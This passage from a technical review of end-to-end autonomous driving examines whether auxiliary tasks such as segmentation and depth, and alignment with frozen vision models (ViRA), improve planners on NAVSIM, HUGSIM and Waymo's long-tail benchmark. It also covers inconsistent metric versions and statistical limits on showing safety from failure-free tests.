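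The simulator also provided perfect labels at no cost. For real recordings, people or other networks must supply the classes, and LiDAR measures distance at only some pixels. Chitta and colleagues acknowledge that real datasets often lack labels of this quality. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) has since retested TransFuser with and without auxiliary tasks on NAVSIM v2, which uses recordings of real streets.

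The full version was still far from safe. An ensemble of the three standard networks, with the safety rule active only while creeping, hit other vehicles 2.45 times per kilometre, about nine times as often as the rule-based expert. Most of these collisions happened during lane changes and turns across traffic.

### Later comparisons

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable End-to-End Driving Model for Implicit Scene Understanding*, found a clearer improvement in safety. Their controller combines camera and LiDAR features in much the same way as TransFuser but has a different set of auxiliary tasks. It detects other road users and predicts their movement, draws an overhead map, identifies traffic lights and stop signs, and classifies the weather. On 42 CARLA routes, the results were:

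| Auxiliary tasks in training | Driving score | Route completion | Infraction score | Vehicle collisions | Red-light infractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.28 | 75.15 | 0.81 | 1.11 | 0.14 |
| All except detection and prediction | 75.93 | 88.94 | 0.88 | 1.06 | 0.09 |
| All except map | 74.61 | 88.11 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| All except traffic rules | 81.51 | 94.12 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
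| All except weather | 78.83 | 93.36 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.08 |
| All four | 86.79 | 94.93 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.08 |

With all four tasks, the car drove further and the rate of vehicle collisions halved. The version without the tasks also lacked earlier LiDAR measurements, but removing only those from the full version lowered the driving score by just two points. Sun and colleagues do not describe a safety rule like TransFuser's. If they used none, that may be why the tasks visibly affected collisions here.

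Some tasks seem to have prevented the errors most closely related to them. Red-light infractions doubled without the traffic-rule task, and vehicle collisions nearly doubled without detection and prediction. But vehicle collisions also rose sharply without the weather task. Sun and colleagues had made the simulated traffic more cautious in rain and fog, which gave the weather label an obvious use. They trained in all eight towns and did not report how much the results varied between training runs.

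*Cognitive TransFuser* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2023) added auxiliary tasks to an earlier version of TransFuser that had none, and kept Town05 out of the training data. On short routes in Town05, the network scored 63.37 with segmentation, 79.34 with a task that only classified the traffic light as stop or proceed, and 78.87 with both. The published score without either was 54.52, but this figure apparently came from earlier work, not from retraining the network on the paper's own data. Comparing the two tasks with each other is therefore safer than comparing either with the original.

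The traffic-light task helped more than segmentation, even though it provides only one label per image and segmentation labels every pixel. The density of the training signal therefore cannot be all that matters. A label closely tied to a driving decision may help more than thousands that mostly describe buildings and sky.

Auxiliary tasks can also prepare a network before it learns to drive. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, the 2023 paper that introduced TransFuser++, describes training the sensor-processing layers on depth, segmentation and vehicle detection alone, then training the whole network on all tasks, including driving. The paper reports that this preparation raised the driving score by four points, while simply training for twice as long brought no benefit. Freezing the prepared layers during the second stage lowered the score by ten points, which suggests that features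 good enough for labelling a scene still need adjustment for driving.

### Objects outside the label list

A segmentation task can teach a network only the distinctions in its list of classes. If a hay bale lies on the road in one of TransFuser's training images, its pixels are classed as "unlabelled", along with everything else that isn't on the list. The network is then trained to give the bale the same label as a wall or the sky. The map task covers only the road surface, and the detection task covers only vehicles. Three of the four tasks therefore don't train the network to develop a feature for hay bales.

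If hay bales never appear in training, the network must still divide its probability among the seven classes when it is shown one. The probabilities always add up to 1, and no class means "unlike anything in the training data". The network may label the bale as road or as a vehicle with high confidence, and the segmentation loss does not train it to detect such errors.

This gap is less serious for TransFuser than for Sim2Seg, because TransFuser's waypoints do not depend on the segmentation map. The model can still learn to stop for hay bales if the expert does so often enough in the recordings, but the auxiliary task doesn't help it learn this.

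Depth prediction is the exception, because every surface has a distance whether or not it has a class. A network that has learned to estimate depth might detect a solid object on the road that it can't classify, though the estimate could be wrong if the object's shape is unlike anything in training. Removing depth had the smallest effect of all in Chitta and colleagues' experiment, but the Longest6 routes test familiar hazards, such as crossing pedestrians and vehicles that run red lights, and were not designed to show whether depth helps with unfamiliar objects.

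Developers can add classes, but they first have to think of the missing object, as with M4World's tree-hauling trucks. The classes also need to be specific enough. In Choi and colleagues' tests, the segmentation task did not measurably reduce red-light violations, while the traffic-light task cut them from more than eight to 1.7 on average. Their segmentation task used the standard classes of Cityscapes, a public dataset, which include traffic lights but not their colour. TransFuser has a separate class for red lights.

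A controller can fail even on an object with a familiar label if its training data contains no suitable response. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) describes a controller, trained with depth, segmentation and object detection, that encountered a pedestrian at night. By the time the headlights revealed the pedestrian, the car was in a situation outside its training data, where the controller had not learned to brake. An expert program that knows every pedestrian's position can brake before the headlights reach them, so its recordings may contain few emergency stops for a controller to imitate.

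## Whether labelled auxiliary tasks are still needed: the ViRA experiments

Chitta and colleagues compared TransFuser's labelled auxiliary tasks with no extra training signal. Developers can now also train a controller to match the internal features of a large vision model, which requires no labels for the driving data. Researchers therefore disagree about whether labelled tasks are still worthwhile.

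Guan and colleagues credit auxiliary tasks with much of the success of modern systems, and consider a task justified if it improves the final plan. The best-known design of this kind is UniAD, which Hu, Yang and colleagues organised around planning (*Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, 2023). It detects and tracks road users, maps the road, and predicts how traffic will move and which areas it will occupy. Hu and colleagues considered planning directly from sensor data, without explicit training in perception or prediction, "inadequate in safety guarantee and interpretability", especially in busy city traffic.

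UniAD's planning results came mainly from open-loop tests on nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded drives. These tests are a poor measure of the value of perception. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2024) describes Ego-MLP, a network that receives only the car's own motion, without images. It matched the best planners of the time on the standard measures of path error and collisions.

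UniAD's planning layers were a bottleneck in a closed-loop test. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a driving score of 45.12 for the original UniAD and 59.44 with new planning layers and a new way of learning speed. The new speed training alone lowered the score to 40.50, because the old layers compressed all the scene information into a single internal query. A network can therefore learn many labelled tasks and still use them poorly when it plans.

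By contrast, *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) presents UAD, a planner that needs no manual 3D labels. Its collision rate three seconds ahead was 0.43%, compared with 0.71% for UniAD, but this was another open-loop test. On long closed-loop routes in CARLA, UAD scored 41.32 points higher than VAD, which uses labelled tasks. The planners differ in much more than their labels, so the comparison cannot isolate the labels' effect.

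*UniTeD* (2026) reports that learning perception and planning together instead of separately raised the original NAVSIM score by 2.8 points. This supports sharing features between the two, but both versions learned perception, so it does not show that a planner needs perception labels. A fairer test is to train the same planner with and without those labels.

### Matching a frozen vision model

*Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* includes such a test and introduces ViRA, a training method in which each camera image passes through both the planner and a large vision model with fixed weights. Two extra losses pull the planner's features towards those of the vision model. Developers discard the vision model after training, so it doesn't slow the planner in the car.

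The first loss concerns how different parts of an image relate to each other:

L_spatial = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵗᵢⱼ ln(Aᵗᵢⱼ / Aˢᵢⱼ)

N is the number of image locations. Aᵗᵢⱼ measures how closely the vision model relates location i to location j, as a share of its total over all locations. Aˢᵢⱼ is the same share when the planner's feature at location i replaces the vision model's. Suppose an image has three locations, and the vision model's shares for one of them are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the planner's shares are all one third, the loss for that location is about 0.30. If they match the vision model's, the loss is zero. The planner can thus learn that two patches belong to the same stretch of road without a "road" label.

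The second loss compares whole scenes. Each network summarises a scene as a vector, and for scene b in a batch the loss is

−ln [exp(zˢ_b · zᵗ_b) / Σ_c exp(zˢ_b · zᵗ_c)]

Here zˢ_b is the planner's summary of scene b, zᵗ_b is the vision model's, and the sum covers every scene c in the batch. The loss is small if the planner's summary is closer to the vision model's summary of the same scene than to the vision model's summaries of other scenes. ViRA also computes the loss in the opposite direction, averages the two, and gives the result a tenth of the weight of the spatial loss.

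The two losses work much better together. TransFuser's score on navtest, the NAVSIM v2 test on real recorded images, rose from 83.6 to 84.3 with the spatial loss alone and to 84.6 with the scene loss alone. With both, it reached 89.0.

What the vision model had learned was essential to the gain. The researchers tested this because any extra losses might have produced the gain by stopping the network from fitting its training data too closely. They kept both losses but replaced the trained vision model with one that had random weights, and TransFuser's score fell to 82.0, below the 83.6 it had reached without any alignment.

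ViRA's alignment is an auxiliary task, broadly defined, because the planner learns an extra target from the features it uses for driving. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether that target must come from labelled driving data.

### TransFuser with and without labels

The researchers trained a camera-only TransFuser with and without two labelled tasks. One task divides an overhead map into seven classes, and the other detects other road users. They aligned the TransFuser with five vision models. DINOv3 learned from general images, VGGT and DVGT specialise in three-dimensional geometry, DA3 in depth, and SAM3 in segmentation. DVGT is the only one they describe as trained on driving data.

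The first two columns of results are navtest scores (EPDMS). The last is the average overlap between predicted and true map regions for the version with labelled tasks:

| Vision model | Score with labelled tasks | Score without labelled tasks | Map overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6 | 82.6 | 36.4% |
| Random weights | 82.0 | 80.1 | 30.7% |
| DINOv3 | 88.8 | 89.1 | 39.4% |
| DVGT | 89.0 | 88.2 | 39.1% |
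| VGGT | 89.3 | 87.6 | 38.6% |
| DA3 | 89.1 | 87.2 | 38.6% |
| SAM3 | 89.0 | 86.4 | 36.9% |

Without a vision model, the labelled tasks added only one point. They had seemed much more valuable in CARLA, where small weaknesses can build up over a whole drive.

Alignment with any of the five trained vision models raised the score more than the labelled tasks did. With the labels, the choice of vision model hardly mattered, and scores ranged from 88.8 to 89.3. Without them, scores ranged from 86.4 to 89.1. The labels thus reduced the loss from choosing an unsuitable vision model. They added 2.6 points with SAM3 but nothing with DINOv3.

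The vision models that improved the map most also tended to be the best substitutes for labels. DINOv3 came first on both measures and SAM3 came last. This suggests that the labels mainly gave TransFuser information about the road layout that the weaker vision models had not supplied.

The ranking of vision models depends on the planner. For TransFuser without labels, VGGT beat SAM3 by more than a point. The researchers also aligned Rap*, a version of RAP's planner that has a different image network and uses neither labelled tasks nor RAP's drawn training images. For Rap*, SAM3 was the second-best choice, with a score of 84.0, and VGGT was the worst, with 79.4. A developer who wanted to avoid the cost of labelling by choosing the best vision model would therefore have to compare the models again for each planner, on a test that resembles the situations the car will meet.

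The results for DiffusionDrive support dropping the labels. DiffusionDrive scored between 91.3 and 91.9 across the vision models with labelled tasks, and 92.3 without those tasks when aligned with DINOv3. The researchers named this last version ViRA-Diffusion.

The ViRA researchers report one score per combination and do not report how much scores vary between training runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. They compared training with and without labels only on navtest, which mostly contains ordinary driving. Any protection from labelled tasks would be most useful in edge cases, but the researchers did not repeat the comparison on navhard, NAVSIM's set of difficult situations, or in closed-loop driving.

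The labelled map task was also a poor safeguard for pedestrians. Its overlap for pedestrians was 0.0% without alignment and at most 0.2% with it, compared with 27.1% and 33.6% for vehicles. The best overlap for static objects was 0.5%. A pedestrian covers very little of an overhead map, so a small position error can reduce the overlap to zero. Even so, these labels can hardly have taught TransFuser much about where people are.

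### A jump in the progress score

ViRA's largest reported improvement to a planner with labelled tasks is DiffusionDrive's gain of 7.4 points on navtest. Most of it coincides with a sudden change in one part of the score:

| | No at-fault collision | Stays in drivable area | Progress | No imminent collision | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 98.2 | 95.9 | 87.5 | 97.3 | 84.5 |
| DiffusionDrive with ViRA | 98.2 | 96.5 | 98.2 | 97.4 | 91.9 |

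DiffusionDrive's progress rose by 10.7 points, while no other part of its score changed by more than 0.6. TransFuser's progress was already 97.9 before alignment, so better features probably do not explain DiffusionDrive's increase.

The two rows probably come from different versions of the metric. *Latent-WAM++* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the same numbers for the original DiffusionDrive, including all nine parts of the score. This suggests that the numbers in both papers come from an earlier source, not from new tests of the planner.

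The copied row is also inconsistent with the EPDMS formula. The four penalty scores fall short of 100 by a total of 6.7 points, and the weighted average of the other five measures falls short by 6.9. Even if no two shortfalls occurred in the same scene, the final score could not be lower than 86.4 (100 − 13.6), but the printed score is 84.5. One possible cause is a version of the metric that calculated the individual scores after excusing violations the human driver also committed, but did not excuse them in the total.

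The human driver's score supports the same conclusion. Tian and colleagues reported a score of 90.3 on navtest in SimScale, while the ViRA paper reports 97.9. The recorded human drives had not changed, so the 7.6-point difference must come from how the researchers calculated the score. This difference is slightly larger than DiffusionDrive's reported gain.

With a progress score of 98.2 in both rows, applying the formula to the printed averages gives about 90.1 for the original DiffusionDrive and 91.0 with ViRA, so around one point of the gain might remain. This is only a rough estimate, because EPDMS multiplies the parts for each scene before averaging.

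ViRA-Diffusion's reported lead over other planners has the same weakness. Its EPDMS of 92.3 is 1.9 points above that of Discrete-WAM, the next-best planner in the paper. But its progress score is 98.2, while the other planners score between 86.6 and 91.1. With Discrete-WAM's progress score of 90.5, ViRA-Diffusion would have an EPDMS of about 90.0, slightly below Discrete-WAM's 90.4.

EPDMS values from different papers may therefore not be comparable, even on the same scenes. TransFuser, for example, scores 83.6 in the ViRA paper and 76.7 in *Latent-WAM++*. Guan and colleagues recommend reporting both the benchmark version and the metric's implementation, which would make such differences easier to detect.

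The comparison of TransFuser with and without labels doesn't have this problem, since every version has a progress score between 97.8 and 98.2. TransFuser's 5.4-point gain from alignment with DVGT is also more credible than DiffusionDrive's, because it came mainly from the score for staying in the drivable area, which rose from 89.6 to 94.1.

### Closed-loop driving in HUGSIM

The researchers also tested ViRA in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator with its own scoring method. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2024) built HUGSIM from more than 70 recorded drives, using 3D Gaussian splatting.

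HUGSIM treats the ground as a series of flat sections because lane markings can otherwise look distorted from positions the real camera never occupied. Developers can add vehicles from a collection of more than 100 scanned cars, which look realistic from every side. Some of the added vehicles replay recorded movements, others follow ordinary traffic rules, and others try to hit the controlled car. For each attacking vehicle, HUGSIM lists the paths that vehicle could physically follow, predicts where the controlled car is heading, and picks a path that comes close to the controlled car without hitting other vehicles. Unlike KING, which plans attacks before the drive, HUGSIM updates its attacks as the controller reacts.

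The driving score combines progress with safety and comfort at each of T steps:

HD-Score = R × (1/T) Σₜ NCₜ × DACₜ × (5TTCₜ + 2COMₜ) / 7

R is the share of the route the car completes. NC, DAC and TTC again stand for avoiding collisions, staying in the drivable area and keeping clear of imminent collisions, and COM stands for comfort. A car that completes 40% of its route with perfect scores at every step gets 0.40, usually written as 40. If a collision is imminent during half of those steps, the score falls to about 26.

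The planners had trained only on NAVSIM data. These are their HD-Scores before and after alignment with DVGT:

| Planner | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | 56.7 → 62.6 | 11.6 → 15.3 | 9.2 → 11.4 | 10.9 → 9.9 | 22.1 → 24.8 |
| DiffusionDrive | 56.8 → 69.3 | 12.4 → 20.7 | 9.7 → 12.0 | 9.8 → 12.3 | 22.2 → 28.6 |
| Rap* | 10.6 → 15.9 | 9.9 → 14.6 | 6.3 → 8.2 | 2.3 → 2.3 | 7.3 → 10.3 |

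DiffusionDrive's improvement here is good evidence that alignment helps it, whatever the correct gain on navtest is. But alignment helps less as the scenarios become harder. On the Extreme level, DiffusionDrive gained 2.5 points, one planner got slightly worse and one stayed the same. The level has 103 scenarios, so DiffusionDrive's gain is equivalent to fewer than three additional perfect drives. Even with alignment, it completed only 27.9% of the distance on these routes.

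Better visual features may help little against a vehicle that is trying to cause a crash. The researchers also show difficult scenes in which aligned planners produced more complete maps but still chose poor paths. They conclude that robust planning also needs better ways to choose a path, use past images, anticipate other road users and act under uncertainty.

Rap* had by far the lowest scores in HUGSIM, although it was the best of the three on navhard, where alignment raised its score from 32.8 to 49.2. It is the only one of the three without labelled tasks, but it also differs from the others in its cameras, output and training schedule, so its poor closed-loop driving is only weak evidence that labels matter. Running TransFuser and ViRA-Diffusion in HUGSIM without labels would be a much better test.

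Results in *Latent-WAM++* suggest that older planners with many labelled tasks remain competitive on the hardest level:

| Planner | HD-Score, Extreme | HD-Score, overall |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 14.3 | 28.9 |
| VAD | 8.2 | 12.3 |
| Camera-only TransFuser | 8.1 | 24.8 |
| Latent-WAM | 18.1 | 28.9 |
| Latent-WAM++ | 13.9 | 30.1 |

UniAD, from 2023, did slightly better on Extreme scenarios than Latent-WAM++, which had the best overall score. UniAD may have had an advantage because HUGSIM includes scenes from nuScenes, the dataset used in UniAD's original tests. VAD also used labelled tasks but did poorly, so the labels alone can't explain UniAD's result.

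HUGSIM scores also vary between papers. *Latent-WAM++* reports an overall score of 24.8 for the camera-only TransFuser without ViRA. In the ViRA paper, the same model scores 22.1 before alignment and 24.8 after it. Different training runs or simulator settings could therefore have as large an effect as the alignment.

Latent-WAM++ is a planner that uses labels indirectly. Like ViRA, it learns from the features of a frozen vision model, but it also runs another frozen network in the car that identifies occupied parts of the surrounding space and assigns each a class. Guan and colleagues warn that permanent outputs of this kind may slow a planner and need extra calibration.

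### Noisy and attacked images

Auxiliary tasks might also help when the scene is familiar but the image is damaged. Sensor noise can make a network mislabel a road, and so can an adversarial attack, which changes pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* (Mao, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) found that attacks became more difficult as they had to disrupt more tasks. Its experiments on two datasets also suggest that training on several tasks makes a network more robust to attacks on just one of them.

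The second finding matters more for driving. An attacker who wants to cause a crash only has to change the planned path and can leave the predicted depth and segmentation intact. An attack would be harder if it had to manipulate every output at once, but that would be necessary only if the car compared its outputs and reacted when they were inconsistent. A controller can't make this comparison if its developers removed the auxiliary outputs after training.

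Depth prediction can make segmentation more robust to both noise and attacks. A network can learn depth without manual labels by predicting how the view changes between images in a video. When the video comes from the same dataset as the segmentation labels, depth prediction helps less against attacks than when it comes from a different one, and it may not help at all against strong noise. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from training on more varied images, which would make it partly an effect of additional data.

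These experiments measure how well a network predicts, not how well it drives. They also don't change what is in the scene, so a network that correctly labels a noisy image of a familiar street may still fail on a clear image of an overturned truck.

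## Testing on rare events: Waymo's long-tail dataset and the limits of sample size

A test built from recordings of everyday traffic mostly measures ordinary driving. Waymo has published a dataset of real scenes that it selected for being rare. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each, with 2,037 for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for testing. The paper gives the total length as about 12 hours, but 4,021 segments of 20 seconds come to about 22. The controller receives images from eight cameras that together cover every direction, the car's recent motion, and a command to go left, right or straight on. It must then plan the next five seconds.

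### How Waymo selected the scenes

Waymo's software had already labelled the objects, road layout and movements in its driving logs. Xu and colleagues searched the logs with hand-written rules based on these labels, combined with language models that can process images. The search picked out 6,888 of 6.39 million miles, about 0.1%. Human reviewers kept 30% of these, or about 0.03% of the total.

That is roughly one mile in 3,100. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would cover about three such miles, so many of these scenes are unusual but not extraordinary. Xu and colleagues also had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the rarity of scenes from several datasets, and their dataset scored highest. The mileage count is better evidence, because Gemini had also helped find some of the scenes.

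The scenes fall into 11 categories. Intersections, debris on the road and pedestrians account for the largest share.

### How raters score a path

In each scene, a labeller selects the critical moment, when the event is visible and the car has just begun to respond. A prediction model proposes up to 64 paths, a program narrows them to about a dozen at most, and raters choose three, at least one of which must be good. Each path starts with 10 points. Raters deduct two points for unsafe driving, illegal driving or a late reaction, and one for needless braking or poor progress. The best path always keeps at least 6 points, the minimum for a path that Xu and colleagues consider safe and feasible.

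The choice of moment may make the test easier, because the controller receives the car's speed and acceleration over the past four seconds, which can include the start of braking. A network could then continue braking without recognising the hazard. ChauffeurNet's developers tried to prevent the same shortcut by hiding the car's past motion.

The Rater Feedback Score (RFS) compares the controller's path with each rated path after three and five seconds:

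score = s × 0.1^max(m − 1, 0)

Here s is the raters' score for that path. To find m, the benchmark divides the distances between the two paths along the road and sideways by their respective tolerances, and takes the larger result. For paths that start at 11 metres per second or more, the tolerances are 4 metres along the road and 1 metre sideways after three seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 metres after five. They shrink by up to half at lower speeds. The benchmark uses the best result among the three rated paths, averages the results for three and five seconds, and raises any result below 4 to 4.

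Suppose the best path has a score of 10 and the other two paths are far away. A plan that is 1.5 metres to the side of the best path after three seconds has m = 1.5 and scores 10 × 0.1^0.5, or 3.2. If it is within the tolerance after five seconds, it scores 10 at that time, for an average of 6.6.

This method can give a high score to a good manoeuvre that differs from the recorded one. It also works for hazards such as a flock of birds, for which collisions are hard to calculate. But the tolerances are generous for emergencies. After three seconds, a plan can be 4 metres further along the road than the top-rated path and still get full marks, even though a car that travels those extra 4 metres could hit a pedestrian instead of stopping in front of them.

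The minimum score of 4 also limits how much the worst failures can lower a controller's average. Suppose one controller scores 8.5 in 95% of scenes and 4 in the other 5%, where its plans are disastrous. Its average is 8.28, higher than that of a controller that scores 8.2 in every scene.

### Current scores

The overall score is the average of the 11 category scores, so a small category counts as much as a large one. *NoRD* (2026), which presents a planner built on a vision-language model, gives a full breakdown for the hidden test set:

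| Category | Example of a scene in the category | NoRD's score |
|---|---|---|
| Single-lane manoeuvres | Passing a vehicle with an open door on a narrow road | 8.31 |
| Construction | A closed road that forces a change of route | 8.07 |
| Intersections | Another driver breaking the rules at a traffic light | 7.93 |
| Multi-lane manoeuvres | Merging on a motorway | 7.83 |
| Cyclists | A cyclist losing control nearby | 7.81 |
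| Special vehicles | An emergency vehicle blocking the road | 7.80 |
| Pedestrians | A pedestrian crossing from behind an obstruction | 7.78 |
| Cut-ins | An oncoming vehicle cutting across the car's path | 7.73 |
| Foreign object debris | An animal or a large box on the road | 7.70 |
| Others | Rare scenes outside the other categories | 7.32 |
| Spotlight | Hand-picked difficult scenes, found with Gemini's help | 6.53 |

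*DriveMA* (2026) reports a Spotlight score of 7.25 for the smaller version of its planner, compared with 8.06 overall. The lower Spotlight score suggests that average performance on rare scenes is a poor guide to performance on the hardest ones.

These are some of the overall results on the hidden test set:

| Planner | RFS | Main feature |
|---|---|---|
| NaiveEMMA | 7.53 | Waymo's baseline, a fine-tuned Gemini model |
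| Poutine | 7.99 | Vision-language model trained with RFS as its reward |
| RAP | 8.04 | Drawn scenes and perturbed paths |
| DriveMA-4B | 8.08 | Planned manoeuvres put into words and checked against the path |
| Alpamayo 1.5 with Q-adaptive guidance | 8.14 | Adjustable influence of written reasoning on the path |

Seo and Joa (2026) report the top score in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* They used Alpamayo 1.5, an NVIDIA model that writes out its reasoning before planning a path, and trained a small controller to adjust how strongly that text affects the path. On 358 validation scenes, the unmodified model scored 8.24 and the version with the controller scored 8.30, so most of the high score comes from Alpamayo itself.

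The leading planners' average scores are too close to rank them with confidence. If scores for individual scenes have a standard deviation of about 2, which is plausible on a scale from 4 to 10, an average over 1,505 scenes has a standard error of about 0.05, and the top two averages differ by 0.06. Comparing the planners scene by scene would be more precise, but that requires their scores on each scene.

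*NativeDrive* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists a score of 8.13 for human drivers on the validation scenes. Alpamayo's similar score on the test set does not show that it drives as safely as a person, because the two scores come from different scenes and a sensible human path loses points if it is far from all three rated paths. Some planners were also trained directly to raise the score. Poutine was trained with it as a reward, and Feng and colleagues fine-tuned RAP with the official scoring program.

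### An auxiliary task with a proper baseline

RAP's high score doesn't show how much data augmentation helps on rare scenes, because Feng and colleagues used NAVSIM to compare results with and without perturbed paths. Xu and colleagues measured the effect of real rare examples by fine-tuning a version of NaiveEMMA on the new training scenes, which raised its score on an internal test from 7.14 to 7.22.

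NativeDrive provides a direct comparison for auxiliary tasks on Waymo's scenes. Fan and colleagues adapted a model that can interpret and generate images. During training, the model also turned the front camera image into an eight-class segmentation map. The planned path could not depend directly on this map, so the task could help only by improving the features that both outputs share. The developers switched off map generation after training.

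They trained the planner with and without this task on a mixture of Waymo, NAVSIM and nuScenes data:

| Training | RFS, validation | RFS, test | Average path error over 5 s, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving only | 7.89 | 7.75 | 3.05 m |
| Driving and segmentation | 7.83 | 7.75 | 2.93 m |

On Waymo's rare scenes, adding segmentation as an auxiliary task brought the planned paths slightly closer to the recorded ones but did not improve the raters' score (RFS). On the original NAVSIM benchmark, a general driving test, it raised the average score over three training runs from 88.23 to 88.64, with a gain in every run. Fan and colleagues report only one Waymo result per version, so a small effect in either direction is possible there.

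The labels may help explain the difference. Another network, trained on the standard Cityscapes classes, produced them, and a program blacked out regions where that network had low confidence. Unusual objects are probably among the most likely to be blacked out, so the task would teach the planner least about the things that make these scenes rare.

### Open-loop scores and actual driving

Xu and colleagues chose an open-loop test because realistic sensor simulation is expensive, and they acknowledge that open-loop testing is a limitation. In a rare scene, the recorded driver has already brought the car to the critical moment at a reasonable speed and position, so the test doesn't penalize a controller that would have arrived too fast.

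Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) tested how well open-loop error predicts driving in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*. They trained many steering networks with different designs and training data, measured each network's error on recordings, and then let it drive in CARLA. Error correlated only weakly with driving performance. Two networks with the same error could drive very differently, and one with a very low error could be "catastrophically bad at actual driving". Bansal and colleagues reported a similar reversal for ChauffeurNet in the same year.

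One reason is that an average error ignores whether mistakes cancel out. Codevilla and colleagues therefore also tested a measure that adds up errors over time:

E = (1/N) Σᵢ |Σₜ (aᵢ₊ₜ − âᵢ₊ₜ)vᵢ₊ₜ|

Here a is the expert's steering angle, â is the network's, v is the speed, and N is the number of starting moments. The inner sum covers a short period after each starting moment i. Suppose two networks are always wrong by one degree at constant speed, but one alternates between left and right while the other always errs to the left. They have the same average absolute error. Over ten steps, though, the first network's errors add up to zero and the second's to ten degrees times the speed, so the second car is far more likely to leave its lane.

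Codevilla and colleagues found that the best of their alternative measures correlated with driving performance more than 60% better than mean squared error did. Including images from cameras pointed 30 degrees left and right also improved the correlation. These images resemble recovery states. Neither remedy adds unfamiliar objects or reactions from other drivers.

Seo and Joa's experiments in AlpaSim provide a more recent check. They measured Alpamayo's open-loop path error on 358 scenes, then let it drive in 300 scenes. A weight of 1 leaves the influence of the written reasoning unchanged, and a weight of 0 removes the text:

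| Weight of the written reasoning | Change in open-loop error | Scenes passed in closed loop | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.3% | 243 | 21 |
| 0.5 | −10.3% | 254 | 10 |
| 1 | Reference | 252 | 13 |
| Adjusted during planning | −16.5% | 262 | 7 |

Removing the text made the planned paths more accurate but the driving apparently worse, though the difference of nine scenes out of 300 could easily be chance. With the weight at 0.5, a 10.3% lower error led to only two more successful drives. However, the version with the lowest error also drove best, so the open-loop test had some value.

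Closed-loop tests of rare events tend to be small because they are slow to run. In SemanticPlan, Gu and colleagues needed 15.1 hours to test a simple planner three times in the scenarios where language models controlled the other road users during the test. For the collision-prone scenarios, they saved the people's movements in advance and replayed them for every planner. This cut the time to 1.5 hours, but those people could not react to the car.

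### What a test without failures can prove

Even a perfect result leaves room for a substantial failure rate. If a controller fails in a proportion p of situations, the probability that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. These are the bounds that several tests could support if a controller never failed:

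| Test | Number of scenes | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenLongTail's events in AlpaSim | About 18 | 15% |
| Seo and Joa's closed-loop scenes | 300 | 1% |
| WOD-E2E test set | 1,505 | 0.2% |
| Rendered scenes in navhard | 4,164 | 0.07% |

For 18 scenes, the exact formula gives 15%, while 3/n gives 17%. Some controllers in Liu and colleagues' OpenLongTail test had no collisions, but their true collision rate could still be 11.1%, the rate measured for the version trained on ordinary drives.

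The bound for navhard, about 0.07%, is too low even for a perfect result, because navhard's scenes are not independent. Many show the same street and traffic from positions half a metre apart. If every group of ten views succeeded or failed together, the test would contain only about 416 independent trials, and the bound would rise to 0.7%.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to road deaths. Crashes in the United States killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that an automated fleet's rate is no higher, the fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Strictly speaking, the count should also start again whenever the developer changes the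 software.

A dataset of rare scenes can reduce this burden. If each of Waymo's 1,505 test scenes represents one rare mile, together they cover the rare part of about 4.7 million miles of driving. If a controller passed all of them and could fail only in scenes like these, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 0.2% per rare mile, or about 0.64 failures per million miles overall. This is still about 60 times the human death rate, though most failures would not kill anyone. The calculation covers only the kinds of scenes that Waymo's search can find.

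Liu and Feng (2024) call this problem the "curse of rarity". Safety-critical events are so infrequent that most driving data contains little information about them, which hampers both training and testing. To estimate a failure rate to within about 10% (one standard error), a tester needs to observe around 100 failures. At human drivers' fatality rate, observing 100 deaths would take about 9 billion miles. Safety-critical events also differ from one another, so even a large collection may contain only one example of a particular kind.

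### The risk from cases nobody listed

A controller's overall risk depends on how often each kind of situation occurs and how often the controller fails in it:

R = Σᵢ pᵢfᵢ

Here pᵢ is the number of times situation i occurs per mile, fᵢ is the probability of failure each time, and R is the expected number of failures per mile.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer has listed 100 kinds of edge case, each of which occurs once per million miles. Better training reduces the failure rate in these cases from 10% to 1%. All the unlisted cases together occur twice per million miles, and the controller fails in half of them:

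| | Failures per million miles, before | Failures per million miles, after |
|---|---|---|
| Listed cases | 100 × 10% = 10 | 100 × 1% = 1 |
| Unlisted cases | 2 × 50% = 1 | 2 × 50% = 1 |
| Total | 11 | 2 |

The total risk falls from 11 to 2 failures per million miles, but half of the remaining risk comes from cases that were never on the list. If the developer reduces the failure rate in the listed cases tenfold again, to 0.1%, a test of those cases will show another 90% reduction. The total risk will fall by only 45%, from 2 to 1.1 failures per million miles.

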